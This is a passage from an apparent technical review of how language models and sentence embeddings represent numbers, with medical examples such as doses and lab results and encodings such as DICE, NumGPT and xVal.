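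When asked whether a given dose was contraindicated at a given level of kidney function, five of the six models were right at least 96% of the time, so the failure is not in reading numbers. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models know the relevant facts but can't combine them. The scoring may also explain part of the result. Models got no credit for answering "neutral", which is defensible because a drug can be dangerous for a patient and still lower blood sugar.

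### Current language models

The closest recent equivalent of changing 79 deaths to 80 is a fact-checking test. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, started with true claims from fact-checking sites, each with its evidence, and edited the numbers. In one of their examples, revenue of 5,000,000 dollars becomes "fifty million dollars", a tenfold error in a different notation. The models received instructions but no worked examples:

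| Model | Same number in words: judged true | Different number in words: judged false | Random number of the same length: judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93% | 57% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 69% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 73% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 86% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 84% | 97% |

The two columns about number words should be read together, because a model that tends to answer "false" does well on one and badly on the other. Their average rises only from 75% for GPT-4o-mini to 82% for GPT-5, although one column alone rises from 57% to 86%. The random replacement results are clearer. GPT-5 judged 24% of the true claims false before their numbers were replaced and 89% after. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 17% to 97%. The earlier failure to notice a wrong number in a claim is largely gone from these models.

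Aarnes and Setty stress that accuracy drops by up to 62 points, but drops of that size come from stranger edits. One edit replaces each digit with a # sign. Aarnes and Setty count "true" as a mistake here, although hiding a number doesn't make a claim false. GPT-5 got 20% right by that scoring. The other edit puts a minus sign in front of a percentage. GPT-5 caught only 33% of those and Gemini 2.5 Flash 55%. This looks like a real weakness, though the result rests on 51 claims. Gemini caught 88% with reasoning switched on and examples of such edits in the prompt.

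Changing the numbers in a word problem no longer lowers the best models' accuracy much either. Ni tested models from early 2026 on GSM-Symbolic, which substitutes new numbers into school mathematics problems, and GPT-5.4 solved 96.8%. These problems take more steps than those in FERMAT, on which no model scored above 23% without extra training. Oddly, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75.7% of the standard problems but 85.5% of a version with an added clause, which should be harder. Gemini 3 solved 26.4% with minimal thinking, although it beat both other models on bare arithmetic. Ni interprets this as difficulty applying numerical skills in context, but a fault in how the test collected or marked the answers could produce the same pattern.

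Long numbers remained difficult. On a set of elementary tasks, GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right answer 77% of the time for numbers of ordinary length and 40% of the time for longer ones. Gemini 3 reached 85% on the longer numbers when it could write out its reasoning first, but this used 21 times as many tokens. An embedding model normally computes its vector in one pass, so it can't write out its reasoning first.

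Language models can also be too sensitive to numbers. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems and found that those containing numbers lowered accuracy more than those without. Accuracy fell only a little for four commercial models but a lot for the rest.

### Reading together and reading apart

Nearly all of the successes above come from models that read both texts at once. With premise and hypothesis in the same input, attention lets the vector at "80 people" draw on the vector at "79 fatalities". The model then has many layers left in which to find the relevant number, work out how the two differ and base its answer on the difference. This comparison need not be exact arithmetic, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) attributes it to heuristics.

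A sentence embedding doesn't allow this. The model computes the document's vector before it knows the question, so the vector for a report with twenty side effects has to store all twenty counts in a form that any later query can pick out. When the query arrives, the system only computes the cosine, and no later step can examine a small difference more closely. Suppose an embedding places the doses from 1 to 100 mg evenly along a quarter circle, as in the earlier example. Neighbouring doses are then 0.9° apart, so changing 79 mg to 80 mg lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.9999. A model that reads both texts together can still classify that difference as a contradiction.

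This is a practical limit, not a proof of impossibility. Qiang and colleagues showed that training can make a single vector change sharply at a threshold. Joint reading makes the comparison possible, but the model still has to learn it. Five of the nine models on EQUATE encoded the two sentences separately and passed both vectors to a small trained network, which is more flexible than a cosine. They scored between 28% and 31% on the Stress Test. Of the three that let the sentences interact through attention, BERT and GPT scored 37% and 36%, but ESIM scored 22%, the lowest of all nine.

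A language model's success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about an embedding model built from it. GPT-5's 89% is evidence that a model can compare two numbers when both are in its input, but an embedding model encodes each text separately, and the pooled vector may not represent the number in a way that affects cosine similarity. Low scores are also weak evidence, because BERT can fail on NLI4CT by relying on shortcuts or lacking medical knowledge, even if it represents numbers well.

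NLI4CT includes one direct test of sentence embeddings, in which they are used to rank the facts in a report by relevance to a statement. Five embedding models scored between 0.749 and 0.777 in mean average precision, where 1 means that all the relevant facts rank above the rest. BM25, a much older method based on matching words, scored 0.786. But this test hardly penalises insensitivity to numbers. If a statement falsely says that treatment lasts 3 hours, the relevant fact is the line that says 14 days, and that line is easier to find with an embedding that doesn't reflect the difference.

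That suggests using embeddings to find candidates and a joint reader to check their numbers. Running a joint reader on every document in a large collection would be too slow, so it can check only the documents that the embeddings rank highest. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 prescriptions for the same drug, 20 of them for 5 mg, and the embeddings rank them without regard to dose. The first 100 will contain about two of the 20, so even a perfect reader that checks those 100 will miss the other 18.

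## Doses, ages and durations: evidence from medical text

Numbers appear in almost every kind of medical text. In *Do numbers matter?*, Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2024) searched four English collections for digits and number words. They found numbers in 90% of 4,993 clinical trial abstracts, in 96.5% of the research passages in a question-answering test, and in every patient description in a test of matching patients to trials, where the numbers included the patient's age.

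The fourth collection, MedNLI, is a medical version of the entailment task. About half of its premises contain a number, but only 1% of its hypotheses do. In one pair, the premise is that a patient's hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, dropped from 29.7 to 22.8, and the hypothesis is that the patient has a bleed. The hypothesis has no number to compare with those in the premise, so judging the pair requires medical knowledge of what the drop means.

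These counts measure how common numbers are, not how often a program needs them. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) reports numbers in 73.5% to 100% of the questions in several medical collections, but the language models tested did only about 0.3% worse on questions with numbers.

### Nine types of number

Mahendra and colleagues sort clinical numbers into nine types:

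| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Cardinal | Number of participants in a trial |
| Ordinal | Tumour stage |
| Measurement | Blood pressure, cholesterol |
| Temporal | "17 June 2024", "two years ago", length of a treatment |
| Frequency | How often a patient takes a drug |
| Proportion | Hospital readmission rate |
| Ratio | Comparison of two quantities |
| Mathematical | Confidence interval, p-value |
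| Non-numerical | COVID-19, disease and drug codes |

They also list eight written forms: digits, numbers with units, fractions, ranges, number words, numbers with a qualifier such as "less than", percentages and Roman numerals. "Take 50 mg twice daily for 3 weeks" contains a measurement, a frequency and a duration, written in two of these forms.

No single similarity rule suits all nine types. Body temperatures of 38.1 and 38.2 °C are practically the same, but two drug codes that differ by one digit can refer to unrelated drugs. Labelled data is of limited help in learning the difference, because only 13% of the numbers in the trial abstracts fell inside the passages that annotators marked as being about participants, treatments or outcomes.

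Hanauer, Mei and colleagues searched about 99 million notes from the University of Michigan's hospitals for unusual numbers (*Complexities, variations, and errors of numbering within clinical notes*, 2019). They found 1,917 impossible dates, such as June 31, along with 29 notes containing "137 year old" and four containing "type 21 diabetes". Some of these may not be mistakes, because the researchers counted matches from an automatic phrase search and did not read the notes. For example, a search for "January 35" could match "Seen in January, 35 weeks pregnant".

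Ordinary variation in notation caused much more trouble than errors did. Hanauer and colleagues searched patients' notes for ten diagnoses and findings, each written with an Arabic numeral and with a Roman one. Searching for "class 3 malocclusion", a misaligned bite, missed 81% of the patients whose notes contained either version, because clinicians usually write "class III". Searching for "type II diabetes mellitus" missed 76%. For eight of the ten, searching for one of the versions missed more than half of the patients.

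An embedding might do considerably better than these exact-match searches. "Type 2 diabetes" and "type II diabetes" occur in the same contexts, so a model should learn similar vectors for them. But "type 1 diabetes" occurs in many of those contexts too, so the model may also give it a similar vector.

### Systems that discard the number

Some older medical systems avoided the problem by replacing numbers with a placeholder before training. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Disease named entity recognition from biomedical literature*, built a program that marks disease names in research abstracts. They replaced every integer and decimal with the word "num" and then trained word2vec on about two million abstracts. They argued that the replacement leaves a sentence's meaning unchanged. It also shrinks the vocabulary, and "num" gets a better vector than 81.6 would because it occurs far more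 often.

The argument is mostly sound for marking disease names, since the average age of the patients hardly affects which words name a disease. But the rule also turns both type 1 and type 2 diabetes into "type num diabetes", so these vectors would be a poor choice for a program that had to tell the two apart. Zhao and colleagues report no harm from the replacement, but they did not test the program without this step, as they did for four other components.

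Siegersma, Evers and colleagues (2022), in *Development of a Pipeline for Adverse Drug Reaction Identification in Clinical Notes*, also deleted doses, but to keep their program from mistaking them for drugs. The program searches the notes of Dutch heart clinics for drugs that caused side effects. It recognises a drug by the cosine similarity between a word's vector and the vectors of known drug names, which catches misspellings and brand names. Because a drug often appears next to its usual dose, word2vec might give the two similar vectors. Siegersma and colleagues wrote the remaining numbers as words, assuming that "sixteen" and "eighteen" would get closer vectors than 16 and 18.

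At its best, the program correctly classified 84% of 988 notes by whether they reported a side effect, compared with 76% for labelling every note as reporting none. Siegersma and colleagues didn't measure how deleting the doses affected accuracy. They found that the vectors for "to lower" and "to increase" were similar, so they had to identify such words by exact matching. Without the doses, the program can't use a change from 100 mg to 50 mg to detect that a dose was lowered.

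### "BS is 68"

Jin, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Hypoglycemic Events From the Electronic Health Record Notes*, did find a drawback. Their program, HYPE, finds sentences that describe hypoglycaemia (blood sugar below 70 mg/dL). Experts labelled 41,034 sentences from 500 notes about patients with diabetes, and 1,316 of them described hypoglycaemia. The best version of HYPE found 86% of these, and it was right about 96% of the sentences it flagged.

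In their error analysis, Jin and colleagues found that HYPE easily recognised "BS is low", where BS stands for blood sugar, but often got sentences like "BS is 68" wrong. It used pretrained word2vec vectors, learned from text in which numbers had been converted to zero to avoid a large vocabulary of rare numbers. The vectors therefore gave the model no way to learn that 68 is less than 70.

Jin and colleagues give other explanations besides the missing value. Notes often leave out the unit, and the model also needs information about which levels count as low. Their other example, a finger-stick reading of 9, shows how confusing a missing unit can be. They take the unit to be nmol/L, presumably a slip for mmol/L, which many countries use for blood sugar. But 9 mmol/L is about 162 mg/dL, which isn't low. If the experts were right to label the sentence as hypoglycaemia, the reading was probably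 in mg/dL.

This error analysis is good evidence that losing numbers matters in a real medical task, but much weaker evidence of how often, because Jin and colleagues call these errors common without counting them. HYPE missed about 180, or 14%, of the sentences that described hypoglycaemia, so lost numbers explain at most that share. The true share may be lower, because some of the missed sentences may have described only symptoms, such as dizziness. The analysis also doesn't show whether the errors came from the lost value, the missing unit or the missing medical knowledge. Testing the effect of the value would require giving HYPE vectors that preserve it and changing nothing else.

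Jin and colleagues compared fixed word vectors with vectors adjusted during training. With fixed, ready-made vectors, HYPE couldn't distinguish "blood sugar is low" from "blood sugar is high". They suggest that the two words have similar vectors because, like 5 and 50, they occur in similar contexts. Adjusting the vectors during training solved this problem and raised the overall F1 score by 3 to 4 points. "High" and "low" presumably occur often enough in the labelled sentences for the model to learn the difference. A particular reading such as 68 occurs less often, so adjusting the vectors would probably work less well for numbers, even if each had its own vector.

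### Comparing numbers separately

A program can account for numbers by comparing them separately from the rest of the sentence. Chen, Du and colleagues (2020) did this in *Deep learning with sentence embeddings pre-trained on biomedical corpora*, using 1,068 pairs of sentences from clinical notes, each pair rated for similarity from 0 to 5 by medical experts. They calculated 14 similarity measures for each pair and combined them with a random forest, a model made of many decision trees.

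One of the measures compares the sentences' numbers separately. It converts digits to words, so 24 becomes "twenty-four", and then applies Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far the word vectors of one text have to move to match those of the other. If neither sentence has a number, the measure is 1, and if only one does, it is 0. The comparison still relies on word vectors, so "five" and "fifty" may score as similar.

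It is unclear how much the measure helped, because Chen and colleagues removed it only together with a measure of shared medical concepts. Removing both lowered the correlation with the experts' ratings from 0.825 to 0.815. The rating scale also penalizes wrong numbers fairly lightly. Experts were to give 3 out of 5 to sentences that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information, which presumably includes a tenfold difference in dose. A model could therefore score such pairs as quite similar and still agree well with the ratings.

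### Computing a vector from a lab result

Del Gaizo, Sherard and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of coronary artery bypass graft outcomes using a single surgical note*, tested whether it helps to calculate a number's vector from its value. They predicted which of 1,738 heart surgery patients would die or have a major complication, using one note from before the operation. Two blood tests of kidney function, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen (BUN), were strongly related to the outcome. The method, ScaleNum, turns a result x into a vector whose coordinates are sums of five terms of the form

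$$y_j = \sigma(a_j \log x + b_j)$$

Training sets $a_j$ and $b_j$, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold change in x shifts the input to σ by the same amount. ScaleNum treats any x below 1 as 1, so creatinine results of 0.7 and 0.9 get the same vector. This probably does little harm, because both are labeled low in the notes.

The researchers scored each version by its AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a patient who had a bad outcome than to one who didn't. With numbers treated as ordinary words, the AUC was 0.788. Masking all numbers except the results of the two blood tests raised it to 0.801, and switching those results to ScaleNum raised it to 0.808. AttnToNum, which uses attention to adjust the ScaleNum vector to the surrounding words, scored 0.821.

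Only 0.007 of the total gain came from calculating the vectors from the values. The effect was larger in a second type of neural network, an LSTM, where the same change raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817 and helped in nine of ten runs. The paper reports a p-value of 0.18 for this comparison in both networks, but applying its test to the published LSTM scores gives about 0.01. This lower value probably overstates the evidence, because the ten runs drew on the same patients.

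ScaleNum may have had little to add because clinicians commonly marked results in the notes with "(H)" for high or "(L)" for low. A network could therefore learn much of what it needed without using the numbers. Notes that give only the number, such as "creatinine 5.2", would be a better test.

AttnToNum also shows why a value has to be read in context. A BUN of 3.4 is low, while a creatinine of 3.8 is high. Because 3.4 and 3.8 are close, ScaleNum gave them vectors with a correlation of 0.999 in the best run. After attention added information from the test name and the "(L)" or "(H)", the correlation fell to −0.876.

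### Four ways to enter a dose

Hospital databases store many doses and results next to short descriptions, such as "Aspirin 300mg Tab." *Unifying Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records Systems via Text-Based Code Embedding* (Hur, Lee and colleagues, 2021) used these descriptions to predict what would happen to patients in intensive care. Its system, DescEmb, computes a vector for each event in a patient's record, such as a prescription or a lab test, and a second network makes a prediction from the sequence of vectors.

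They compared four ways of including the number. The first left it in the text as written, for BERT's tokenizer to split. The second split it into single digits. The third also gave each digit an extra learned vector for its place, so that the first 1 in 1351 differs from the last. The fourth processed the value with a separate small network and attached the output to the vector of the description.

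The table shows the results for a fine-tuned BERT on eICU, a database from many American hospitals. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more of the affected patients with fewer false alarms:

| Form of the number | Diagnosis | Death | Stay over 3 days | Stay over 7 days | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.574 | 0.177 | 0.520 | 0.196 | 0.283 |
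| Single digits | 0.591 | 0.223 | 0.530 | 0.216 | 0.284 |
| Digits with place vectors | 0.594 | 0.224 | 0.536 | 0.220 | 0.289 |
| Separate network | 0.562 | 0.230 | 0.523 | 0.216 | 0.272 |

Hur and colleagues conclude that digits with place vectors work best overall, and suggest that place vectors help the model understand numbers better. But most of the improvement in these results comes from splitting the digits, which raised the score by an average of 0.019. Place vectors added only 0.004. On MIMIC-III, a database from a single hospital, the averages were 0.014 and 0.001.

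The ranking also depends on the model that encodes the descriptions. With a recurrent network that Hur and colleagues had first trained to fill in missing words, leaving numbers as written scored best on four of the five eICU tasks. All four methods include the values, so the comparison can't show how much doses and lab results contribute to the predictions.

### Moving an embedding from children to older adults

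DescEmb and ScaleNum learn their vectors for one set of predictions, while a general embedding has to serve queries that nobody anticipated. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that a general embedding contains at least the rough age of the people in a clinical trial. They used the general model BGE-large to embed trial abstracts and trained a language model to write each abstract from only the abstract's embedding. They then found the direction in the vector space that best separates trials on children from trials on older adults.

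Moving an embedding along this direction changed the ages in the generated abstracts. A large enough shift completely replaced one age group with the other. Smaller shifts produced some abstracts with ages in between, but also a mix of abstracts about children and abstracts about older adults.

The direction could reflect words rather than numbers, because abstracts about children often include "paediatric" or "school", and the two groups have different diseases. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the embedding distinguishes a trial on 60-year-olds from one on 70-year-olds, or whether a search for one would rank it above the other.

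### Changing the size of a finding

In *QureRadEmbed*, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (September 2026) ran a test closer to the dose test, using the size of a finding on a scan instead of a dose. They first tested the general model they started from, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, on sets of three descriptions, checking whether it placed the first closer to whichever of the other two better matched it in size. The model was right 52.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the descriptions differed in whether the finding was on the left or the right, it was right 66.1% of the time.

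They then trained the model on about 1.3 million reports of chest X-rays and CT scans. A language model extracted details such as size, side and severity, and fixed rules turned these into a target similarity for each pair of texts. For two sizes a and b in the same unit, the rule is

$$s(a, b) = 1 - 2\,\frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

Sizes of 49 and 50 mm have a target similarity of 0.96, while 5 and 50 mm have a target of −0.8. The training only requires the cosines to rank the pairs in the same order as these targets, not to equal them. Later stages added artificial descriptions that differ in one or two details.

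On new artificial descriptions, the trained model ordered more than 98% of the comparisons correctly for each of ten details, including size. But after the second of three training stages, a match in size could outweigh a mismatch in side. In pairs that varied in both, the average cosine was 0.117 higher for findings on opposite sides than for findings on the same side. The third stage reversed this, and same-side pairs then averaged 0.602 higher. It also lowered accuracy on an older set of size comparisons from 99.8% to 70.7%, so the model's accuracy on sizes depended heavily on how the test presented them.

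The more sensitive model was also better at search within radiology. Given a report's findings section, it ranked the matching conclusion first among 2,336 candidates 86.0% of the time, up from 72.8% for the original model. But its agreement with human ratings of sentence similarity fell from 0.428 to 0.246 in one radiology test, a trade-off similar to the one Xu and colleagues found with image captions.

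Prabhu and colleagues also trained small linear layers on the finished embedding, each to produce a similarity score for one detail. On average, each score had a correlation of 0.94 with the target for its own detail. A search system could therefore check size and side separately using the same stored vector, although the researchers have not tested this.

Errors were much harder to detect in whole reports than in isolated descriptions. Prabhu and colleagues introduced an error into one sentence of a report, such as a wrong size, side or severity, or a missing finding. They checked whether the faulty report was less similar to the original than a harmless paraphrase was. By cosine similarity between whole reports, it was less similar only 54% of the time, for both X-rays and CT scans. A paraphrase makes many small wording changes, which together often moved the vector more than the error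 did.

Comparing the reports sentence by sentence raised accuracy to 62% for X-rays and 72% for CT scans. GREEN, a language model that processes both reports together, reached 74% and 78%, but took 2,755 seconds to compare 1,000 pairs, while the whole-report embeddings took 8.8 seconds. When the error swapped left and right, cosine similarity between whole-report embeddings was correct less than 10% of the time, even though the same model had correctly ordered more than 98% of the isolated comparisons of side.

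## Number encodings: computing the vector from the value

A language model normally has to learn from text that 50 is more than 5. A number encoding skips this step by computing the number's vector from its value, as Del Gaizo and colleagues did with blood test results. A program first finds the numbers in a text and converts them to values, so "2,300", "2300" and any other spelling the program recognises get the same vector.

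Computing the vector from the value directly addresses two of the proposed causes of insensitivity to numbers, arbitrary splitting and shared contexts. It doesn't change topic-based training or pooling, which come later in the process, so a better number vector improves a sentence embedding only if enough of its information remains after those steps.

### What the vector should preserve

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, list nine properties that an encoding for language models should have:

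- Each number takes up a single token.
- Each value has exactly one vector, and the vector determines the value.
- The arrangement of the vectors reflects the order of the numbers and the distances between them.
- The encoding covers all the sizes and precisions that the application needs.
- The value survives normalisation, a step in which the network rescales each vector to a standard size.
- The vector stays accurate when the network calculates with few digits to save memory.
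- The vector changes smoothly with the value.
- A slightly noisy vector still decodes to the right number.
- A network can learn to do arithmetic with the vectors.

Kreitner and colleagues wanted language models to calculate. An embedding model doesn't calculate or write numbers out, so the last two properties matter less for it. Order and distance matter more, because cosine similarity compares the vectors directly.

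The distance between two numbers can mean their difference or their ratio. Measured by difference, 5 and 6 are as far apart as 500 and 501; measured by ratio, 5 and 50 are as far apart as 500 and 5,000. For doses, the ratio is usually more important, and an encoding that preserves differences can do badly on ratios.

### DICE: the value as an angle

Sundararaman, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Methods for Numeracy-Preserving Word Embeddings*, built an encoding called DICE so that cosine similarity falls as the difference between two numbers grows. The developer chooses a range from a to b, and DICE spreads the numbers in it evenly over half a circle:

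$$\theta(x) = \pi\,\frac{x-a}{b-a}, \qquad e(x) = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

With a range of 0 to 100, 5 is at 9°, 6 is at 10.8° and 50 is at 90°. The cosine between 5 and 6 is 0.9995, and the cosine between 5 and 50 is 0.16, which is about right for doses. With a range of 0 to 1,000, the angles shrink to 0.9°, 1.08° and 9°, and the cosine between 5 and 50 rises to 0.99. Rounded to two decimal places, the vectors for 5 and 6 are both (1.00, 0.02), so a network that calculates with low precision could lose the difference.

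Numbers outside the range get a random angle. Sundararaman and colleagues chose ranges that left out about 2% of the numbers in their texts, but that 2% might well include unusually large doses, which are the most important ones to find in a medical search.

In Naik and colleagues' tests, DICE placed a number's true neighbour closest to it 96% of the time, compared with at most 18% for ordinary word vectors. It also matched every digit to its number word. Both results are unsurprising, because the formula builds in numerical order and DICE's developers gave "3" and "three" the same vector. The probing results are slightly more informative. For integers from 0 to 999, the typical error in decoding a number from its vector was 0.83 with DICE and 13.8 with GloVe, and the typical error in adding two numbers was 2.8 with DICE and 16.5 with GloVe.

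The version in these tests has 300 dimensions instead of two, and it no longer spaces numbers evenly. Its coordinates are

$$v_d = (\sin\theta)^{d-1}\cos\theta \quad (d < D), \qquad v_D = (\sin\theta)^D$$

With D = 300 and a range of 0 to 1,000, this formula gives 0 and 50 a cosine of 0.99, but gives 450 and 500, which are also 50 apart, a cosine of 0.02. Numbers near the middle of the range are therefore much easier to tell apart than numbers near the ends, such as small doses.

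Sundararaman and colleagues also used DICE to predict the order of magnitude of a hidden number in a market comment. Their F1 score was 75.6, compared with 71.5 for the best earlier system. They used a different network from the earlier systems and didn't report results for the same network without DICE, so it's unclear how much the encoding contributed. They also doubted that a vector based only on value is ideal for reading text, where the surrounding words carry information about a number's size.

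Their alternative was to leave BERT's own number vectors in place and add a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{num}} = \left(\frac{2\,|x-y|}{|x|+|y|} - \bigl(1-\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})\bigr)\right)^2$$

Here **x** and **y** are the vectors at two numbers after BERT's last layer. The term is zero for 5 and 6 when their vectors have a cosine of 0.82, and for 5 and 50 when the cosine is −0.64. This target cosine depends on the ratio of the two numbers, so it is also −0.64 for 50 and 500. The term closely resembles the rule for sizes that Prabhu and colleagues later used to train embeddings of radiology reports, except that it applies to the numbers' own vectors rather than the pooled vector.

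On questions with numerical answers, the extra term raised BERT's F1 score by at most about 1 point, from 90.3 to 91.4 after three rounds of training. It worked best with a weight of 0.001, and the results got worse as the weight approached 1, apparently because forcing the vectors into numerical order interfered with the rest of the task.

### Mixing prototypes

DICE vectors have no connection to the words that usually accompany a number. Jiang and colleagues kept that connection by choosing a few hundred typical numbers from their training text, called prototypes, and learning a vector for each. Any other number gets a weighted average:

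$$e(n) = \sum_{p} w_p(n)\, e(p), \qquad w_p(n) \propto \frac{1}{|f(p)-f(n)|}$$

In one of the two versions, the function f is logarithmic for numbers above 1, so the weights depend on ratios. The other version calculates the weights from overlapping bell curves.

Suppose the only prototypes are 1, 10 and 100. The weights are then:

| Number | Weight on 1 | Weight on 10 | Weight on 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
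| 5 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

If the three prototype vectors are at right angles to each other, the cosine is 0.99 between 5 and 6 and 0.60 between 5 and 50. In practice, the model learns the prototype vectors during training, and two prototypes that occur in similar contexts can still end up with vectors that are close together.

On the neighbour test, the version with the formula above put the true neighbour closest for 68% of numbers, compared with 12% when every number had its own learned vector. A control did better, at 84%, using a fixed vector with the logarithm of the value in one coordinate and the same constant in all the others.

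That control did very badly when the task involved words. Jiang and colleagues hid a number in each of 1,400 Wikipedia sentences and, for each sentence, ranked all 1,400 numbers by how well their vectors fitted the surrounding words. The right number had an average rank of 344 with the bell-curve prototypes, 600 with separately learned vectors and 686 with the fixed vector, compared with about 700 for guessing. Number vectors can evidently preserve numerical order very well and still be nearly useless alongside word vectors that were not trained to work with them.

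On the task of labelling numbers in a clothing shop's chat logs as heights, weights and so on, the bell-curve prototypes scored an F1 of 90.8 and separate vectors scored 90.3. With a tenth of the training data, the scores fell to 78.5 and 75.8, a wider gap. This fits the idea that a computed vector helps most with numbers that training covers poorly.

Prototypes can't separate different uses of the same number, though. Jiang and colleagues give the example of 2019, which may be a year or a quantity but gets the same vector either way.

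### Grouping numbers by size

*Numeracy enhances the Literacy of Language Models* (Thawani, Pujara and Ilievski, 2021) compares six ways of giving numbers to BERT. The most successful method, exponent embedding, sorts numbers into bins by size and learns one vector for each bin. In the method's original form, each bin covers one power of ten, so 5 and 6 share a vector and 50 has a different one. The paper instead uses 200 bins between 0.0001 and 1,000,000, with the top of each bin about 12% above the bottom. This gives 5 and 6 different vectors, because 5 falls into bin 93 and 6 into bin 95, while 50 falls into bin 113.

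The numbers 45 and 50 are both in bin 113, so "Take 45 mg daily" and "Take 50 mg daily" would be the same input. No amount of training would let a search for an exact dose distinguish them. The method also doesn't make neighbouring bins similar, since it learns each bin's vector separately.

The task was to predict hidden words, rather than numbers. In one example, the sentence says that something weighs either 100 or 10,000 pounds. Standard BERT predicted "statue" in both cases, while BERT with exponent embeddings predicted "bomb" for the lighter object and "car" for the heavier one. The table shows how often the top prediction was right in market comments and in Wikipedia sentences with measurements:

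| How BERT receives the number | Market comments | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 57.8% | 63.7% |
| One vector for all numbers | 57.4% | 64.0% |
| Standard tokens | 57.9% | 65.6% |
| Vector computed from the value | 58.9% | 64.5% |
| Exponent embeddings | 60.0% | 66.2% |

The gain of just over 2 points that Thawani and colleagues emphasise is for market comments. On Wikipedia, which BERT had already been trained on with standard tokens, the gain was 0.6 points. In market comments (first row), standard BERT predicted words almost as well with the numbers deleted, so the numbers helped it very little, and exponent embeddings made them useful.

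Thawani and colleagues kept all of BERT's layers fixed and trained only the number vectors and the final word predictor. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to add number vectors to an existing model without retraining all of it. They also report better results for both units and other words, but for units this holds only on some measures. The top prediction for units was right 71.1% of the time with exponent embeddings and 72.3% with standard tokens. With about 700 units in the sample, that difference could be chance.

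### Separating size from digits

Bins lose precision, so Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *NumGPT*, combined a learned vector for the power of ten with a computed one for the digits. Their model writes each number in scientific notation, as a mantissa f times a power of ten. The exponent selects a learned vector, and each coordinate of the mantissa's vector measures how close f is to a fixed point $q_i$ between −10 and 10:

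$$n = f \times 10^{e}, \qquad v_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(f-q_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The three example numbers become 5 × 10⁰, 6 × 10⁰ and 5 × 10¹. With the published setting of σ = 0.5, the mantissa vectors of 5 and 6 have a cosine of 0.14, while those of 5 and 50 are identical. If the vectors for exponents 0 and 1 are at right angles, and exponents count as much as mantissas, the overall cosine is 0.57 between 5 and 6 and 0.50 between 5 and 50, so a tenfold error would reduce the similarity only slightly more than an error of 1 mg.

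The encoding also jumps at every power of ten. The number 9.9 has a mantissa of 9.9 and an exponent of 0, while 10 has a mantissa of 1 and an exponent of 1. Under the same assumptions, their cosine is about 0. Agrawal and colleagues use mantissas and exponents in their search system DeepQuant, but they pass them to networks trained to compare quantities. Unlike cosine similarity, these networks can learn to correct for such jumps.

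NumGPT's results come from sentences built from templates, with the same templates in training and testing but different numbers. The models below had no earlier training, and each answered true or false:

| Task | GPT | GPT with DICE | NumGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a plausible weight for two eggs? | 79.0% | 73.7% | 97.2% |
| Is a 30-year-old younger than a 40-year-old? | 95.2% | 75.1% | 95.5% |
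| Is this the right sum or difference? | 49.9% | 49.2% | 88.1% |

NumGPT was much better at estimating and calculating than a GPT that read numbers as ordinary tokens, but the two did equally well on comparisons. DICE scored 20 points lower on comparisons. The NumGPT paper suggests that DICE's vectors for close numbers are too similar for the network to tell apart. If so, preserving closeness made comparisons harder, even though comparison seems like the task DICE should suit best.

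### xVal: the value as a length

*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) is an encoding designed for scientific data, where small changes in the input normally cause small changes in the output. It replaces every number with the same placeholder token, learns a vector u for that token and multiplies u by the number's value. The three examples become 5u, 6u and 50u.

These vectors differ in length but point the same way, so the cosine between any two positive numbers is exactly 1. The value starts to affect the direction when the network adds another vector, such as the one that marks the token's position. If that vector is as long as u and at right angles to it, 5 and 50 have a cosine of 0.984 after the addition. But as the value grows, the sum points more nearly along u, and normalisation then removes most of the information left in the length. Kreitner and colleagues point out that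 this is why xVal has to scale its inputs to a range of about −5 to 5. Doses from 0.1 to 1,000 mg would be spread very unevenly over that range.

A second version of xVal uses several learned vectors, each sensitive to a different scale:

$$e(x) = \sum_{i=-k}^{k} \tanh(10^{i}x)\,u_i$$

With k = 1, the weights on the three vectors are 0.46, 1.00 and 1.00 for 5, and 0.54, 1.00 and 1.00 for 6. For both 50 and 500, all three weights round to 1.00, so distinguishing 50 from 500 requires a larger k.

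Golkar and colleagues trained models from scratch on weather records and simulated planetary orbits, and compared xVal with four ways of writing numbers as tokens. On temperature forecasts, xVal had a mean squared error of 0.0043 and the best alternative had 0.0045, a difference within the variation between runs. But xVal took 9 hours to train, while the alternative took 19.

xVal's clearest advantage was on values missing from the training data. When the size of a planet's orbit fell in a gap between training values, xVal's error was about 25 times lower than that of the best token method. Most token methods never predicted a value they had not seen. For values within the training data, the best token methods were about 13 times more accurate than xVal. All methods were poor at inferring a planet's mass, and xVal's error was about four times that of the best one. Golkar and colleagues suspect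 that mass is too uncertain for a model that has to output a single number.

### Fourier codes: a dial for every digit

Large language models represent numbers partly as waves, and some researchers have tried to build the waves in from the start. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) suggests this could help. Models trained on addition from scratch were less accurate than pretrained ones, but they became as accurate when given the pretrained number vectors, which contain such waves.

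FoNE, by Zhou and colleagues, has a sine and a cosine for every power of ten. Kreitner and colleagues describe it in a form that amounts to

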